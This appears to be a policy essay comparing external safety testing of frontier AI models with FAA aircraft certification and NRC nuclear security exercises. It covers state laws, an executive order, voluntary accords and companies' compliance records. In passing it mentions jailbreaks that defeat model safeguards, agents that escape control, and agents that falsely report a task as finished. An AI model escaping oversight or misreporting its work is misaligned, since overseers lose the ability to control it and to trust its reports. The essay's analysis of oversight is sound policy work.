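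In February 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this. The framework's wording was ambiguous, and OpenAI argued that it required those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods.

SB 53 also lets a developer remove trade secrets or security-sensitive material from its published documents, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. METR had to obtain a similar right to disclosure by agreement with Anthropic. The California rule covers only the developer's own documents, so a contract can still prevent an outside tester from disclosing cuts to its report.

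New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to the California law, so developers must likewise describe their use of outside assessors but don't have to hire any. It is stricter in other ways. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days, and repeat violations can bring a $3 million penalty. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

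The version New York's legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause, which the amendments removed, would have given the state a legal basis for stopping a release because of a bad test result. Neither state law now specifies a test result that would block a model's release.

### Early access for the American government

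Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a test that the government runs itself, but only for hacking abilities and only for developers that agree to take part. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a process with three parts:

- The government develops a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
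- A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the order treats AI as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. That helps explain why much of the order concerns using the models to defend government systems, but little of it covers what should happen if a test goes badly.

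Outsiders know little about how the process works. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) describes as confidential. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside can catch errors. The order also gives no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although partners get early access to very capable models.

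There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, since it could show criminals which abilities most worry the government. The threat that nuclear plants must withstand is secret for a similar reason, but the NRC still publishes how many exercises it ran and how they ended. The NSA could likewise publish how many models it assessed each year, how many it designated, and how long each developer gave it for the assessment, without revealing any test questions.

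Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, his administration used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. The American government can therefore stop a model in practice, but it did so with a power designed for other purposes. Anthropic had no published standard specifying which jailbreaks would lead to a suspension, whereas an aircraft manufacturer knows which requirements its aircraft must meet.

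Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on September 24 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation, or about $91 million over a year. That is far more than either state can impose, but much less than the EU's maximum for a large company.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

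The most specific American promises about outside checks are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Trump and leaders of six companies signed the two-page document on September 29. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, developers should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
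2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

This is a sensible structure, and the fourth layer would help findings get past managers to the board. But the Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

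The companies added deadlines in December. By December 31, 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for their technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording for the last step, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, is softer. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance.

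These dates are in an odd order, because an auditor checks a company against a standard, but the companies will hire their auditors up to a month before the standards have to exist. Each company will also write its own standard. A careful auditor could use that month to criticize a weak draft, but others could simply confirm in February that the company is following whatever it wrote in January.

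The Accord sets no deadline for audits, as Stan points out. It also has no test of an auditor's competence, no definition of independence, no requirement to publish the results and no penalty for a company that ignores them. The Accord calls for an independent auditor, but the December statement, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, refers only to "an external auditor".

Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, says that under the Accord a firm could help a developer design its safety controls, agree to a narrow audit of those controls, and issue a favorable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a similar complaint in Federal News Network. Their criticism is correct, but both sell audits, and accreditation built around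 conventional auditing could favor firms like theirs over small groups that are better at attacking models.

Governments outside the United States have mostly offered promises too. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". That wording lets a company skip outside testing without breaking its promise if it never considers testing appropriate. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

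### Whether developers kept earlier promises

Sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, which included testing by outsiders before release. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. Some of them may have had good security that they never described, so the scores reflect how much companies disclosed as well as what they did.

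In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed, and by December 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies. Some of the other signatories had no model near the frontier, so the shortfall is smaller than it looks. But the Seoul text, much like the Paris Call, asked companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so even a company that published on time had promised little about independent testing.

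In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only three of the seven companies in its safety index (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological or cyber terrorism.

Late or missing reports were another problem in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until mid-April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. In February, xAI published a draft safety policy and promised a final version within three months, but it took about six months to publish one.

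None of these companies had to pay a fine, and the first two could argue that their promises did not apply, because Google had labeled its early release experimental and OpenAI decided for itself what counted as the frontier. The record suggests that the six signatories of the White House Accord will probably announce auditors by the end of December or soon after, because hiring one is cheap and easy to verify. It gives much less reason to expect all six to choose demanding auditors or publish an unfavorable report, since the Accord leaves both decisions to them.

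### The three sectors side by side

The table uses American rules for aviation and nuclear power. AI has two columns because the law that requires testing is European, while the promise to hire auditors is American.

| | Aircraft (FAA) | Nuclear plant security (NRC) | AI under EU law | AI under the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal law; no certificate, no passengers | Federal law since 2005; NRC practice since 1991 | AI Act, Article 55 | None; voluntary |
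| Who picks the tester | The FAA, or the manufacturer with FAA approval of each new member of its unit | The industry supplies attackers; the NRC chooses targets and judges | The developer; the Commission can also appoint experts | The developer |
| Tester's qualification | Technical knowledge and experience that the FAA accepts | NRC standards for attackers' training and fitness | None in Article 55; three conditions in the voluntary Code | None stated |
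| Pass mark | Written airworthiness standards | Guards protect the target set | None in Article 55 | None; companies write their own standards |
| Frequency | Before a new design enters service, with later production inspections | At least every three years | No fixed interval | No fixed interval |
| Result of failing | No certificate, a grounding or a production limit | Prompt protective measures and repair; the NRC can close a plant | Required changes, fines, restriction or recall | The company should fix the problem |
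| Publication | Standards are public; audit scores may not be | Yearly totals, without plant names | Article 55 requires none | None required |

The nuclear column describes the current system, including the grading the NRC plans to abandon. If plants run their own exercises after 2028 and nobody counts how many they lose, the nuclear column will look more like the last column.

On paper, the EU's penalties are comparable to the FAA's. The larger difference is that a manufacturer needs the FAA's approval before it can put a new airliner into service, whereas an AI developer can release its model in Europe without the Commission's approval. Delay costs the manufacturer money, which gives it a reason to answer the FAA's questions, but it costs the AI developer nothing once the model is released. The Commission would then have to act against a product that millions of people were already using.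 The NRC faced the same problem at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant that was already operating.

### What carries over to AI

Aviation and nuclear power provide good evidence against relying on a company's account of its own product. Boeing decided that the 737 MAX's new software was a minor change, and the FAA accepted that. Nuclear plants had improved their guard forces before the mock attacks of the 1990s, and nearly half still lost. Both failures could have happened without dishonesty. People who build a defense, whether a fence or a content filter, tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it.

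A company also seems more likely to act on a finding when someone can withhold something it wants, as the FAA did when it limited Boeing's production. AI has one similar case. Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's jailbreak as minor, but trained a new classifier against it after the government forced the model off the market. That fix may not have been worth much, so a power to halt should be backed by good testing.

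Critics of mandatory testing say it delays useful products. Executive Order 14409 states the administration's view that America leads in AI because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Delays do real harm, particularly to defenders who want the newest model to find flaws in their own software. But only a handful of developers operate at the frontier, and they already arrange outside tests before many releases. For them, the main added burden of a legal duty would be losing control over who tests, when they test and what is published.

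### Where AI differs

Aircraft must meet a specified level of safety, but AI systems have no equivalent requirement. Requiring good testing methods without specifying a result, as is often suggested for AI, would not reproduce how aviation achieves its safety. Rules for airliners require that a catastrophic failure of a system be "extremely improbable", which engineers interpret as about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone could not demonstrate this. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a billion would take three billion flight hours without a failure (by the 3/n rule), or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

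Aircraft engineers calculate the risk of failure from the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). This works because engineers understand why parts fail and can keep the causes separate. Nobody can yet calculate from a model's weights how often it will help someone build a weapon, and one clever attack may defeat several safeguards at once. An AI certificate would therefore rest almost entirely on tests, and a regulator should not present it as offering the same level of assurance as an airliner's.

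That is a strong argument against copying the certificate, but a weaker one against compulsory testing. Mock attacks on nuclear plants test whether the guards can stop a certain kind of attacker. They don't estimate the probability of a meltdown either. AI regulators could set a similar test, requiring, for example, that a skilled team with $50,000 and two weeks be unable to get reliable help with a biological weapon. The figures would be somewhat arbitrary, as were the number and weapons of the attackers that nuclear plants had to defeat, but a regulator could raise the figures as attacks improved.

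The pace of AI releases is a harder problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after publishing the system card for GPT-5.6. The NRC, by contrast, has up to 18 months to decide on a new reactor. Even the 30 days of government access in Executive Order 14409 would take up more than half of those eight weeks. Developers can also make small changes to filters within a day, so a full review of every version is impossible.

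Aviation deals with a milder form of this problem by reviewing only what has changed, an approach that failed with the MAX. Repeating old tests is easier with AI, because it is software. A developer could run the same automated attacks on every new version and send the results to the regulator, which would call in human testers if the results worsened or the model gained a new ability. Developers already have tools to run such attacks. Human testers would also need to return at regular intervals, because the automated tests would miss new kinds of attack.

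The threat to AI is also more open-ended. A nuclear plant has a perimeter and a short list of equipment to protect, but a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways to list. Once someone has published a universal jailbreak, thousands of people can use it, whereas a successful raid on a reactor can't be copied and shared in the same way. A compulsory test should therefore concentrate on a few severe harms, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and agents that escape control, and could not certify a model as safe in general. It should also assume that attackers share what they find, so a defense should pass only if the developer can quickly detect and close a published jailbreak.

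### When checks become rituals

Another objection is that compulsory checks become less effective over time. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine a company's systems of control instead of what those systems are meant to control. The paperwork then improves while performance stays the same. The FAA's local inspectors had a similar problem when they placed fake bombs in uncluttered bags.

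The White House Accord's auditors assess whether controls are working. An auditor could do that by trying to get past the controls, or by confirming that a committee met and signed the minutes. The second method is cheaper and less likely to upset the client, so the Accord is vulnerable to audits that check only paperwork. This weakness does not depend on whether the audit is compulsory, because an auditor hired voluntarily and under pressure to keep the client has at least as much reason to choose the easier method.

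Making the test adversarial partly solves this problem, since it is hard for a developer to use meeting minutes to explain away a jailbreak that works. Regulators can also change the testers and methods regularly, and let testers keep some attacks secret until the exercise. They could also plant known weaknesses in a model and withdraw approval from an auditor that missed several, although the developer would have to help prepare the model.

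The worst outcome would be a strict law with almost nobody to enforce it. An understaffed agency would have to delegate the tests to the developers, as the FAA did with Boeing, and the public would trust the results more because they carried the government's name. This is a reason to hire testers before passing a broad mandate, and to start with the few developers and risks that an agency can handle.

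### Audits for insurers and customers

Some people would rather leave the task to the market. Insurers pay when things go wrong, so they have a reason to inspect before they sell a policy. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, built its business on inspecting the boilers it insured. Customers can also demand evidence before they buy. Desai describes a new joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that sets standards for AI agents. The offering combines a standard audit of a company's security controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter.

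A quarterly retest suits AI far better than the nuclear industry's three-year cycle, and private standards can change much faster than law. A hospital that buys an AI agent can also seriously penalize the seller by refusing to renew the contract. Private standards enforced this way may well work better than regulation for harms that fall on the customer, such as leaked records or a false report that a task is finished.

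It works less well for harm to everyone else. Most victims of an engineered disease would not be the developer's customers, and the damage could exceed anything an insurer could pay. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Even nuclear power relies on a federal law that limits what operators owe after an accident.

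Nuclear power also offers the best example of private inspection. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners of American reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member's reactors. Its ratings are confidential, but a poor one can raise a plant's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits the institute with large improvements in safety and argues that operators cooperated because an accident at one plant could have closed them all.

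He also describes its limits. For years, the institute criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. The private inspectors understood the problem before the government did, but the owner acted only after the NRC shut the plant down.
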